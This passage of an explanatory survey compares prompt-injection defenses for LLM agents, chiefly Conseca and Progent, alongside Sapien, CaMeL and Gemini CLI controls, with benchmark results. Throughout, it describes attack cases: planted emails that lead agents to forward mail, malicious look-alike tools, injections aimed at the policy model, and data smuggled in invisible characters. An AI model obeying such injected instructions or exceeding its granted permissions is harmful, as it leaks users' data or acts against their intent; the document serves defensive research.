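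In the earlier request to send Bob a document, his address and the document's name are both in the shared meeting notes, which the policy model can't read. If the trusted context includes Bob's address, the policy can restrict the email to him, and an attacker can't redirect it by changing the address in the notes. If it doesn't, the policy has to allow a wider range of recipients or block the task. The document is harder to protect because the list of file names doesn't show which one Bob asked for, so a hijacked agent might still send him the wrong file.

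### The prototype test

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on a Linux machine with tools for handling email and files. They invented 10 users, filled their folders and mailboxes, and wrote 20 tasks, such as emailing a backup of important files or removing duplicate files and reporting how many. Each task required several tool calls and some judgment, such as deciding which files were important.

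They compared Conseca with no policy and with two static policies, which stayed the same for every task. The averages are over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Denied inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive (nothing that makes changes) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Six tasks usually failed even without a policy, because they needed more than the 100 actions allowed or were too complex for the simple agent. With Conseca, the agent usually failed at two more: taking notes from Bob's emails for an agenda and writing summaries of important emails to a file. It failed at the same two under the permissive policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian say both policies denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file for the summaries, and the agent couldn't find another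 way. That explanation is plausible for Conseca but puzzling for the permissive policy, which forbade only deletion.

To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email from an employee asking for all emails about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to `employee@work.com`. Without a policy, the agent forwarded emails even when the user had only asked it to sort them into categories. Conseca denied forwarding for every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails." They consider forwarding appropriate there, since the user had asked the agent to carry out such requests. But the policy would also have allowed it if an attacker had broken into the employee's account and sent the email.

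Sixteen of the 20 tasks involve sending an email, so a tool filter could not have removed the email tool for those tasks, and any denial had to come from the limits on arguments. But Tsai and Bagdasarian don't report how often the agent tried to forward anything, so it is hard to tell how much those limits were tested.

The test is too small to show much more than that the idea can work. With five trials of 20 tasks, the difference between 12.2 and 12.0 is one run out of 100. The restrictive policy was bound to score zero because every task required the agent to change something. The test included only one planted request, and nobody tried to write an attack that would get around Conseca, so the results don't include an attack success rate. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and say that a proper evaluation would need data from real users' tasks.

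### Bad guesses, unseen data and sequences of actions

Conseca depends on the policy model correctly understanding what the task requires and what the user would accept. If the policy model gets this wrong, the enforcer will consistently apply the mistaken policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls for developers to combine generated policies with formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the policy enforces the intended constraints. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to verify that a policy captures what a user meant by an ordinary sentence. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose more modest measures, such as letting users override a denial or undo what the agent did.

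The policy model also can't predict actions that depend on data it hasn't seen. The paper's example is a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, which raises the same problem as Alice's to-do list did for plan-then-execute agents. Progent handles this by letting the policy change during the task.

Conseca also checks each action without considering the ones before it. Sending one email is harmless, but sending hundreds can flood an inbox, and every one of them may satisfy the policy. A policy also cannot state that the agent should reply only if the sender asked for a response. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. A hijacked planner sees both trusted and untrusted information, so it can predict what the policy will allow and combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence.

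*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Tsai and Bagdasarian co-wrote, addresses both the unseen data and the sequences. A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. Rules that check one call at a time can allow the payment tool, but the policy model doesn't know the recipient or the amount when it writes them. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the user's transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone who sent money that week, for the same amount. The policy model writes this test in advance without ever seeing the transactions, and software applies it once the data arrives.

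When a request leaves part of the task to another source, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. This avoids permitting everything at the start, but anyone who can edit the list may be able to influence what the agent is allowed to do. Sapien is stricter than Conseca about the initial policy. It bases that policy only on the request and the tool documentation, so an attack hidden in an email address or file name can't affect it.

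Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien much more thoroughly than Conseca. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools did. Across four models, agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. These results are encouraging for generated policies, but they don't show how well Conseca's simpler rules would do.

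Writing a policy also takes Conseca up to several seconds per task. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest using a smaller model or storing policies for common requests.

### Task-based checks in products

Google has added a version of Conseca to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent for programmers. The settings page lists it as `security.enableConseca`, which is off by default. When a user turns it on, a language model is supposed to "generate and enforce security policies" based on the user's prompt. According to Gemini CLI's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the log entries for Conseca's verdicts can include the reason and the name of the tool.

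In Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, a model writes the policy but ordinary software enforces it. The description suggests that in Gemini CLI a model does both. If so, an injection that had taken over the agent could try to mislead the enforcing model through the arguments of a tool call. This kind of persuasion doesn't work on a regular expression, although the expression may be badly written.

Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* describes a separate set of controls that software also enforces. Users and administrators write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's approval. A rule can apply to a whole tool or only to calls with certain arguments. For instance, a programmer might let the agent run `git status`, which reports changes to a project's files, without asking each time. If several rules match a call, the one with the highest priority applies. As in Conseca, a denial can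 come with an explanation. But these rules don't depend on the request, so a command allowed for one task is allowed for all tasks.

In Google Cloud's semantic governance, a model checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and against rules that administrators write in plain English, such as an $80 limit on refunds. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the model should refuse the call and give a reason. Like Conseca, this check depends on the task, but it doesn't produce a policy for the task that a person could inspect beforehand.

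| Check | Who writes the rules | What decides on each call | Does it depend on the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca, as published | A model, for each request | Software | Yes |
| Conseca in Gemini CLI | A model, for each request | Apparently a model | Yes |
| Gemini CLI's policy engine | Users, administrators and Google | Software | No |
| Google Cloud's semantic governance | Administrators | A model | Yes, unless administrators turn that part off |

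A model can apply rules that are hard to express in code. Google's example is a rule that the agent must verify approvals before submitting an invoice. But the model may judge similar calls differently, and it reads material that a hijacked agent has written, including the arguments of the call it is judging. Chrome's checking model, described earlier, has a similar weakness. Software can enforce an $80 refund limit by comparing two numbers, so that rule doesn't need a model.

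Sapien combines the two methods. Software checks the order of the calls and most of their arguments, and a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions that code can't settle, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

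## Progent: a generated policy that can change during the task

Conseca's policy stays the same once the agent starts work, so it can't adapt to a to-do list that the policy model has never read. Progent also has a policy model and an enforcer, but its rules can change as the agent gets more information.

Shi and colleagues give examples of two problems with a fixed policy. In one, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. The agent doesn't know Apple's account number yet, so a policy based only on the request has to allow payments to any account. Once a trusted tool has looked up the number, a tighter policy could allow payments only to that account.

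In the other example, a fixed policy is too strict. An agent is collecting employees' hobbies from Slack for the company website, and one employee has posted a link to a blog. Opening the blog would help with the task, but nobody could have predicted from the request that the agent would need permission to visit it.

An attacker gains little from the tighter payment rule, but would benefit if the agent could open new websites. The current version of Progent therefore applies a new policy automatically if the policy only removes permissions, and requires approval if it adds any.

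### What a rule contains

A Progent rule either allows or forbids calls to a named tool. It can set conditions on the arguments, and it specifies what happens when the software refuses a call. In simplified notation, one rule for the earlier request to send a schedule to John Doe would be

`allow send_email when recipient == "john.doe@company.com"`

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. A rule can combine conditions with "and," "or" and "not." Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data. Models already write tool calls in the related JSON format, which probably helps them write the rules correctly.

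The enforcer handles each tool call as follows:

1. It selects the rules that name the tool.
2. It checks the "forbid" rules. If the call meets the conditions of any of them, the enforcer refuses it.
3. It checks the "allow" rules. If the call meets the conditions of any of them, the call runs.
4. If no rule applies, the enforcer refuses the call.

Suppose a company forbids all email to outside addresses, and the policy model writes a rule that allows email to anyone. The agent can still email only colleagues, because the company's rule comes first. If the policy model writes no rule for the payment tool, the agent can't make payments, because step 4 refuses by default.

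When Progent refuses a tool call, it can end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the agent a message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the message, which explains the refusal and tells the agent to try another tool or other arguments. They tested this on an agent that writes code to answer questions about medical records. An attacker had planted false examples in the agent's reference material, and these led the agent to try to delete the database. When Progent blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code and could still answer the original question.

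A person wrote the rule against deleting the database as a generic rule, which applies to every request. It stopped every attack in that test. The policy model writes a separate set of rules for each request, at first using only the request and the tool definitions. It may revise these rules later, but it can't change the generic ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that generated rules don't guarantee a correct policy. Hand-written rules give firm guarantees about whatever they cover, but writing them for every request would take too much work.

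Progent doesn't depend on how an agent works internally. A developer can wrap each tool in Progent's software, which in an early version took about 10 lines of code. A user can also run Progent as a proxy, a program that relays the agent's messages to its model and tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, so it could work even with some commercial agents whose code is secret.

### Four policies for Alice's to-do list

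Shi and colleagues' main example is the request to carry out the tasks in Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week," which asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy changes as the agent works, from P1 to P4. A simplified sequence might look like this:

| Policy | What has just happened | What the agent may do | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user has made the request | Search for Alice's email with that subject | Starting policy |
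| P2 | The agent has read the to-do list | Also read recent messages, look up Slack accounts and send Slack messages | Wider |
| P3 | The agent has found the user's Slack account | The same, but send Slack messages only to that account | Narrower |
| P4 | The agent has read the recent messages | Only send a Slack message to that account | Narrower |

P1 is tight because the user named both the sender and the subject. An injection in another email can't affect the agent at this stage unless the search returns that email.

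The move to P2 is the risky one because the new permissions come from Alice's email, and Progent can't verify that Alice wrote every item on the list. If someone has added an item asking the agent to forward invoices to an outside address, the policy model may propose a permission for that too. Somebody then has to decide which of the new permissions the user would want.

P2 also lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone until it has found the right account. If the agent reads a malicious message before then, an injection could make it send private information to another Slack user. The policy model could avoid this by leaving out the sending permission until the agent has found the account. But adding the permission later would widen the policy again, so the user might have to answer a second prompt.

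P4 removes permissions that the agent seems to have finished with. If the agent later needs to check something in the messages, the enforcer will block the call, and restoring access will require approval. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this sort of problem in tests of Progent with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies. In 16 cases, Progent allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task but blocked the same call at another valid point.

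### The policy model reads what the agent found

After a tool call, Progent decides in two steps whether to change the task's rules.

1. The policy model receives the tool definitions, the user's request and the call the agent has just made. It answers yes or no to whether the result might require a new policy. Reading a relevant file might, while sending an email usually wouldn't.
2. If the answer is yes, the policy model also receives the result of the call and the current rules, and writes new ones.

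Step 1 leaves out the tool call's result so that an injection in the result can't influence the decision to update the policy. This separation is incomplete because the policy model still reads the call's arguments, where a hijacked agent could put an attacker's text.

In step 2, the policy model reads the result, which may contain an injection. Conseca's policy model never does this. Reading the result is hard to avoid for Alice's list, because the policy model can't add the right permissions without knowing what the list contains. The instructions for step 2 tell the model to permit only what the user's task requires, but it may not follow them when it reads an attacker's text.

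*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that a malicious tool result could cause an earlier version of Progent to relax its rules when it updates the policy. The current version still lets the policy model read such results, but the model can now only propose a policy, which software checks before it takes effect.

### How software recognizes a wider policy

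Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A call is in A(P) if it matches at least one "allow" rule and no "forbid" rule. Changing P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Any other change is an expansion.

Some changes remove one permission and add another. If P allows email to Bob and Carol, and P′ allows email to Bob and Dan, both policies allow two recipients. The change still counts as an expansion because P didn't allow email to Dan.

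Comparing the text of the two policies wouldn't be reliable. Deleting a "forbid" rule makes a policy shorter but may allow more calls. Differently worded rules can also have the same effect, as with "the amount is at most 100" and "the amount is not greater than 100." Trying every possible call isn't practical either, because there are too many possible names, amounts and messages that an argument could contain.

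Progent instead uses a logic solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions all at once. The solver looks for a call *c* such that

*c* ∈ A(P′) and *c* ∉ A(P)

Progent looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If it finds one, the change is an expansion. If it proves that no such call exists, the change is a narrowing.

For example, suppose P allows payments of up to $500 to Apple, and P′ allows payments of up to $200. No amount is both at most $200 and greater than $500, so the solver finds no solution and the change is a narrowing. If P′ instead allows payments of up to $800, it allows a $600 payment that P does not, so the change is an expansion.

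The solver doesn't read the user's request or the attacker's text, so an injection can't cause it to treat an expansion as harmless. But it also doesn't check whether a new permission makes sense, so it classifies both permission to open an employee's blog and permission to pay a thief as expansions.

Changes that narrow the policy can take effect automatically because they don't let the agent do anything it couldn't do before. Changes that expand it need approval because the policy model may have based them on an attacker's text. Requiring approval for every change could catch mistaken narrowings, but it would produce many more approval requests, most of them for changes that can't give the agent new powers.

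### What monotonic confinement guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. If nobody approves an expansion, the set of permitted calls can stay the same or shrink, but never grow:

A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃) ⊇ …

The agent can therefore make only calls that P₁ allows, and the policy model wrote P₁ before the agent read any tool results. Even if an injection takes over both the agent and the policy model, the agent gains no new permissions. If the user approves an expansion, the same guarantee then applies to the wider policy.

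*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Progent's checks on tool calls as a rigorous guarantee with a limited scope. Many defenses offer no guarantee this definite. Progent's checks do not cover the information behind a call, so a call can comply with the rules even if that information is out of date or comes from an unknown source.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that P₁ is a good policy. If P₁ allows payments to anyone, an injection can exploit that permission until the policy model removes it, if it ever does. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models withheld permissions that tasks needed and granted others that they didn't need. A policy can therefore obstruct the user's task while still permitting an attack.

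Later updates may not fix a loose rule. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and change the monthly rent payment to the new amount, $1,200. Progent's policy let the agent change the correct payment, but to any amount.

Narrowing the policy can also be harmful. In the earlier example, the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the shared meeting notes. Suppose P₁ allows email to any colleague. If someone has replaced Bob's address in the notes with another colleague's, the policy model may write a new rule that allows email only to that colleague. Progent would apply the rule automatically, because P₁ already allowed that address. The agent could then send the document to the wrong colleague but not to Bob.

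If P₁ didn't allow any email, adding the address from the notes would be an expansion, and the user could notice that the address wasn't Bob's. The banking example avoids the problem differently, by taking the account number from a tool that the developer trusts.

An injection could also make the policy model remove permissions that the task needs. This would stop the agent from finishing its work, but it wouldn't violate monotonic confinement, which only limits what the agent can do.

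### Results on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for both the agent and the policy model in their main tests. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, so the policy model could give the agent new permissions after reading an attacker's text. Monotonic confinement is meant to prevent this. The low attack success rates are evidence that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies, even after reading these particular injections. They don't show whether the guarantee holds, because it applies only when a person or program can refuse an expansion.

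The initial policy produced most of the improvement. Without updates to that policy, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. The policy model writes the initial policy before it reads any tool results, so an injection in those results can't affect the initial policy.

Shi and colleagues made two changes to AgentDojo. They left out two attacks in the travel setting that try to make the agent choose one legitimate hotel over another. Each would have been paired with 20 user tasks, so this removes 40 of the original 629 pairs. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could simply change it, and that even a person couldn't detect the deception. That is a fair reason to treat these attacks as a separate problem, but omitting them means the 1.0% result excludes a kind of harm that Progent isn't designed to stop.

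The other change was to the scoring of an attack in the Slack setting. AgentDojo counts this attack as successful if the agent attempts a certain tool call, even if Progent blocks it. Shi and colleagues checked these cases by hand and corrected the scores.

Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools that the attacker had added. The policy model allowed these tools because their names and descriptions were very similar to those of legitimate tools and they seemed relevant to the user's task. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified them without knowing which tools to trust.

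Limiting expansions wouldn't fix this, because the policy model reads the tool descriptions before it writes the initial policy, so a malicious tool can be part of P₁. A developer who knows which tools are trustworthy can solve the problem with a generic rule that allows only those tools. In an earlier version of the tests, a hand-written policy of this kind reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

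### Four ways to handle an expansion

A developer who uses Progent has four options for updates:

- **Don't update the policy.** The agent keeps its initial policy, which gave the 2.5% attack success rate on AgentDojo. It can't do most of what Alice's email asks, and any rule that was too loose at the start stays loose.
- **Refuse every expansion.** The policy can still narrow, and monotonic confinement holds for the whole task. Shi and colleagues found this to be the safest of the automatic settings, but it also rules out Alice's list.
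- **Approve every expansion.** This is the setting behind the 1.0% result. It lets the agent respond to new information without interrupting the user, but relies on the policy model to resist injections.
- **Ask the user.** The agent can gain new permissions, and the guarantee holds between approvals. Its safety depends on the user's answers.

In an earlier version of the paper, policy updates raised the share of tasks the agent completed in AgentDojo's Slack setting from 61.9% to 90.5%, with no attack present. Some of the calls it needed weren't predictable from the user's request, as with the link to the employee's blog. In the banking setting, updates mainly improved security, reducing the attack success rate from 9.7% to 2.8%. Some initial policies there were too broad, and the policy model tightened them once it had more information.

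Sharma and colleagues also found that updates mostly removed permissions the agent didn't need. They checked whether Progent would allow each of thousands of possible tool calls, including many that no agent had attempted, and gave more weight to the more harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the policy model, keeping the initial policy left about 1.6 times as much unnecessary access open as updating it did.

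Asking the user to approve policy changes need not produce many prompts. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates required approval, because the rest narrowed the policy. That is a clear advantage over IsolateGPT, which could ask for up to five approvals to send one email. But the figure depends on the tasks, and AgentDojo's requests often cover most of what the agent needs to do. An agent that regularly works through other people's to-do lists would probably need to expand its policy more often.

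Fewer prompts might also make users pay more attention to each one. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, because their "manual approval" setting simulated users' decisions. They assumed a highly security-conscious user who would never give the agent unrestricted access to a sensitive tool, such as one for payments, and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients.

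The second assumption leaves out much of the difficulty, because a real user has to work out whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a new supplier or a thief. The simulated results show how well Progent can work when someone decides correctly, but not how often people would. In the study of agent overreach described earlier, participants often approved excessive actions when the agent asked.

### Attacks aimed at the policy model

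An attacker who knows about Progent can write an injection that targets the policy model as well as the agent. Shi and colleagues tested three such attacks, again approving every expansion automatically, which they describe as simulating a user who always makes the risky choice.

Two of the attacks used hand-written text to make the policy model permit the calls the attacker needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that searches for effective injections automatically. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly. This is better evidence than the standard benchmark attacks provide, because these attacks were designed to target Progent. But approvals were turned off, so the test measures the policy model's resistance to injections, not the protection that approvals add.

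The averages can also hide weaknesses in particular settings. In an earlier version of these tests, with three somewhat different attacks, the overall rate rose from 2.2% to no more than 4.0%. But one attack raised the rate from 2.8% to 12.5% in banking, where a wrong permission is likely to be most expensive, and another raised it from 5.7% to 10.0% in travel.

The effect of updates also depends on which model writes the policies. In the earlier tests, updates improved both security and utility when GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them. With four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, updates brought little extra utility and substantially increased the attack success rate. Shi and colleagues suggest that these models were more easily manipulated by injections or used incorrect information in the new rules. All these models are now old, but the result shows that automatic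 approval is risky, because an update by a weak policy model can leave the user less safe than no update.

With automatic approval, a developer who switches to a cheaper policy model to save money could weaken the defense without changing anything else. The cost gives developers a reason to try. In the earlier tests on AgentDojo, an average task took 13.25 seconds with Progent:

| Part of the work | Average seconds per task |
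|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 4.50 |
| Writing the initial policy | 1.55 |
| Updating the policy | 7.20 |
| Checking tool calls | 0.002 |

Enforcing the rules took almost no time, but updating them took longer than the task itself. These measurements predate the current approval system, so they don't include the time a user would spend answering its prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest turning off updates when the request already contains enough information, or training a small model specifically to write policies.

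### Attacks and agents outside Progent's scope

Progent isn't designed to stop an attacker who can reach their goal through calls the task requires. If a user asks an agent to choose and book a hotel, false reviews could make it choose the attacker's hotel. The policy has to allow a booking before the agent has chosen a hotel, so it would allow this one. The same problem arises when a permitted call has a harmful argument that the rules don't restrict, such as the wrong rent amount or false information in the body of an email.

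Progent also doesn't check the agent's answers to the user. An injection could make an agent give a false summary of a contract, or tell the user to call a fraudulent phone number. Neither requires a tool call, so the enforcer can't block them. The user might then do what the agent couldn't, such as paying the attacker.

Progent also excludes agents that work through a screen, because its rules, like CaMeL's policies, can't determine what a click will do. Shi and colleagues suggest that future policies could restrict clicks to part of the screen, such as the window of a permitted app, and that a model able to interpret images could write these rules. But one window may contain both "reply" and "delete" buttons, so a rule that only limits clicks to that window would still let the agent delete the message.

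## Where each design places trust, what it blocks and which tasks it gives up

Each of the six designs depends on a part that must work well and that an attacker must not be able to influence. The table lists these parts, what each design stops, and how much of an existing agent a developer must rebuild.

| Design | What it keeps apart | Who writes the rules | What must work correctly | What it blocks | What gets through | Changes to an existing agent |
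|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The plan, from anything the agent reads later | A model, as a list of calls | The planner and the tool descriptions | Calls outside the plan | False values and text in planned calls | Planning before reading, and software that enforces the plan |
| Dual-LLM | The model that chooses calls, from untrusted text | Nobody, beyond the privileged model's choice of calls | The privileged model and the controller | Injected text on its way to the model with tools | False values inside variables | Two models and a controller |
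| CaMeL | The same, with labels on every value | A model writes the program, and people write the policies | The planner, interpreter, labels and policies | Calls outside the program, and values the policies reject | False values and text that the policies accept | A new planner and interpreter, plus labels and policies for the tools |
| IsolateGPT | Each app, from the others | The user, by granting permissions | The hub, the app descriptions and the user's answers | Exchanges between apps that the user refuses | Attacks inside one app, and false values in approved exchanges | A model and a process for each app, and fixed message formats |
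| Conseca | The policy model, from untrusted content | A model, once per request | The policy model, the trusted context and the enforcer | Calls outside the policy | Harmful calls that the policy allows | Two hooks in the agent's loop |
| Progent | The policy model, until the first tool result | A model, with updates; people can add fixed rules | The first policy, the enforcer, the solver and whoever approves expansions | Calls outside the current policy | Harmful calls that the policy allows, and false answers to the user | A wrapper around the tools, or a proxy |

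### Mistakes in a plan and mistakes in a policy

In all six designs, a model reads the user's request before the agent opens any untrusted content. In a split agent such as CaMeL, that model plans the agent's actions. In Conseca and Progent, it only sets which actions are allowed, and another model, which reads everything, including the untrusted content, chooses the actions.

If the plan for the request to send today's schedule to John Doe leaves out reading the calendar, John gets an empty email and the user soon finds out. The agent will also carry out a plan that contains a damaging step, such as deleting the wrong folder. But the attacker's text never reaches the planner, so the attacker did not cause these mistakes.

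Suppose a policy model allows email to any address when the task only requires emailing John. Normally the agent sends John his schedule and nothing looks wrong. But if a stranger's meeting invitation hijacks the agent, it can send the whole calendar to the attacker.

People quickly notice a policy that is too tight because it stops legitimate work, but a policy that is too loose is harder to notice because the task still succeeds. A developer who adjusts the policy model in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about tight rules, and may loosen the policies without learning which were already too loose.

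Writing a correct policy is also hard because the policy model often has little more than a one-sentence request to work from. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the task needs.

An example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues shows how the two kinds of design handle missing details. A user asks an assistant to "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The request doesn't name the collaborators, so the assistant has to identify them from recent meetings and emails. A program in CaMeL's style can find the names and send each person the same fixed message. Someone who tampers with the mailbox might get added to the list, if the policies accept the address, but would learn only about the vacation.

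Conseca's policy model doesn't receive the names either, unless the trusted context includes them. It might allow email to anyone in the company. A hijacked agent could then send any message to any colleague, unless the policy also restricted the message content.

CaMeL's hand-written policies can also be too loose, but this usually does less damage because an attacker can exploit a loose policy only if the program already contains a call useful to them. In Conseca, the generated policy is the only limit that software enforces.

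This advantage disappears when the plan is as broad as a loose policy. Garby and colleagues observed a CaMeL program with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote a single file choose almost freely among the tools.

### "Perform the tasks in my urgent emails"

The designs differ most on requests whose steps are written in untrusted content. For example, a user who says "perform the tasks in my urgent emails" wants the agent to follow instructions that other people wrote.

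Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a web page that loads scripts from other companies. Browsers handle such scripts fairly safely because the page's owner decides which to include, and the browser tracks where each came from and restricts what it can reach. Agents lack reliable versions of these safeguards, and nobody has chosen in advance which instructions they should accept.

Plan-then-execute agents, the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL in effect cannot fulfill a request to carry out tasks listed in emails. They can fetch the emails, and a dual-LLM agent can copy the tasks into a to-do list, but the model chooses the tool calls without access to the tasks. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, a blog post on CaMeL, calls this the "data requires action" failure.

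*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several defenses on AgentDyn, the benchmark of longer, open-ended tasks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, with or without an attack. A current model might do better, because CaMeL depends heavily on its planner and the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. But even a better planner couldn't write steps for instructions it isn't allowed to read.

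Developers can get around the refusal by letting the planner read the emails and write a new plan, but then an injection can reach the planner too. Prudentia, the planning agent described earlier, asks the user to vouch for an email before the planner reads it.

IsolateGPT would also leave the decision to the user. Its email app can read the tasks and start on those that need only email. The hub warns about any app that wasn't in its original plan, but for this request it can't predict which apps the emails will require. Genuine tasks and attacks would therefore tend to produce the same warning, which would give the user little help in deciding.

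These tasks usually require Progent to expand the agent's permissions, and the developer sets whether it refuses, asks for approval or approves automatically despite the risk. Shi and colleagues say the underlying difficulty is that legitimate and malicious requests for new permissions both arrive through the same channel, tool results. A developer can reduce the number of approval prompts by automatically approving expansions for some tools, such as those that only read trusted local data.

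Conseca sets its policy before the emails are opened, so the policy must either allow a broad range of actions or block much of the work. In the prototype test, this was the only request for which Conseca allowed the forwarding instructed in the planted email.

That test provides little evidence about whether an agent could finish such work under a Conseca policy. In the most similar task on Tsai and Bagdasarian's list, the agent had to answer urgent work emails and file them in folders. It usually failed even without a policy, because it ran out of its 100 permitted actions.

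Designs that ask the user for approval differ in how much each approval allows. Prudentia asks whether to trust an email, and one "yes" covers everything in it, including an instruction the user missed. Progent asks whether to grant certain permissions, so a hidden instruction triggers another prompt only if it needs a permission the user has not granted. Progent's approvals are narrower, but it may prompt the user more often.

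How much these refusals matter depends on how often people make such requests, and researchers disagree about that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expect the assistant to lose little by following a fixed plan. Li, Liu and colleagues say real agent tasks are typically open-ended. Benchmarks can't settle the question because their designers chose the tasks. The 860 WebArena tasks that Piet and colleagues judged plannable in advance support the first view, while AgentDyn, built around open-ended tasks, supports the second. Records of what people ask their agents to do would be better evidence than either benchmark.

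### Harm inside permitted actions

An attacker who can't add a tool call may still be able to corrupt one that the user wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give three examples of this for an agent that books hotels. Text in a hotel's description could make the agent choose that hotel, book an expensive suite when the user asked for a simple room, or put the user's personal data in the booking's comments field.

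Rules on single calls, such as Conseca's and Progent's, can stop some of this. They can require a simple room if the user asked for one, and an empty comments field if the policy model includes that rule. But they can't prevent a biased choice of hotel, because the policy has to allow a booking at any suitable one.

Labels help most with the personal data. In a system that tracks who may read each value, the comments carry the restrictions of whatever data the agent used to write them. If the hotel isn't an approved reader of the user's data, a policy can block the booking even if nobody considered the comments field. The protection also holds if the attacker disguises the data, since the label depends on where the text came from.

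The same applies to the body of an email. Suppose an injection makes the model that writes John Doe's schedule add details from a confidential file in invisible characters. The email would pass a rule on the call because the recipient is right and the message looks ordinary, but the label would show that the message drew on a file John isn't allowed to read.

Labels are less useful against false information. If the injection only changes the time of a meeting, the message contains nothing that John shouldn't see. CaMeL could still label the text as coming from an untrusted source, and a policy could require approval for such text. But the same policy would also stop an accurate schedule that includes an invitation from someone else. Hotel recommendations have the same problem, because even a fair one depends on descriptions and reviews that other people wrote.

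The result also depends on how finely the system assigns trust. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent that can email Alice either the user's schedule or a summary of recent news. The paper's system warns the user about the news, which might contain false claims or phishing links, but not about the schedule if the user has marked the whole calendar as trusted. A stranger's meeting invitation would then count as trusted too, whereas CaMeL trusts an event's description only if the user wrote it.

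Rules that cover several calls, such as Sapien's, can provide some of this protection without labels. For example, Sapien's refund rule stops an attacker from inflating the amount, but only if the record of the earlier payment is correct.

Some attacks don't change any tool calls. In an example from Li, Liu and colleagues, an attacker injects an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the agent's final answer. The user then makes the booking, so the enforcer has no tool call to block. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers willing to alter their agents could filter tool results or keep agents from reading risky sources. Kim and colleagues' system warns the user when a final answer contains untrusted data.

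### The case for each family

As Tsai and Bagdasarian point out, one advantage of Conseca over a split agent is that the model choosing the actions still has access to everything. The agent can read a search result and try something else if the result is useless. Foerster and colleagues found with their split agent for screen-based tasks that losing this ability can be a serious drawback.

Conseca also requires few changes. A developer adds one hook that gets a policy when the user makes a request and another that checks each action before it runs. Tsai and Bagdasarian say it took less than a day to add an email tool and some of Linux's file commands to the prototype.

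Shi and colleagues make a similar argument for Progent, which treats the agent as a black box. They added it to agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular toolkits, and to OpenHands, a finished product. For OpenHands, they only had to redirect the agent's connections to Progent's proxy. Attack success fell to around 1% in these tests, and utility stayed high. The proxy can't check built-in tools whose calls bypass it, so agents with such tools need code changes.

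The case for splitting the agent begins with doubts about current language models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on these models. They prefer agents that do less but can resist injections by design.

A split-model design also removes a choice that a generated policy leaves to the attacker. Under a generated policy, a hijacked agent can pick the most harmful of the permitted calls, or repeat a permitted call. In a split agent, the attacker's text can't change which calls are available, and the program determines when each one can run. This matters most for requests that would need a broad policy, such as a message to an unknown list of collaborators.

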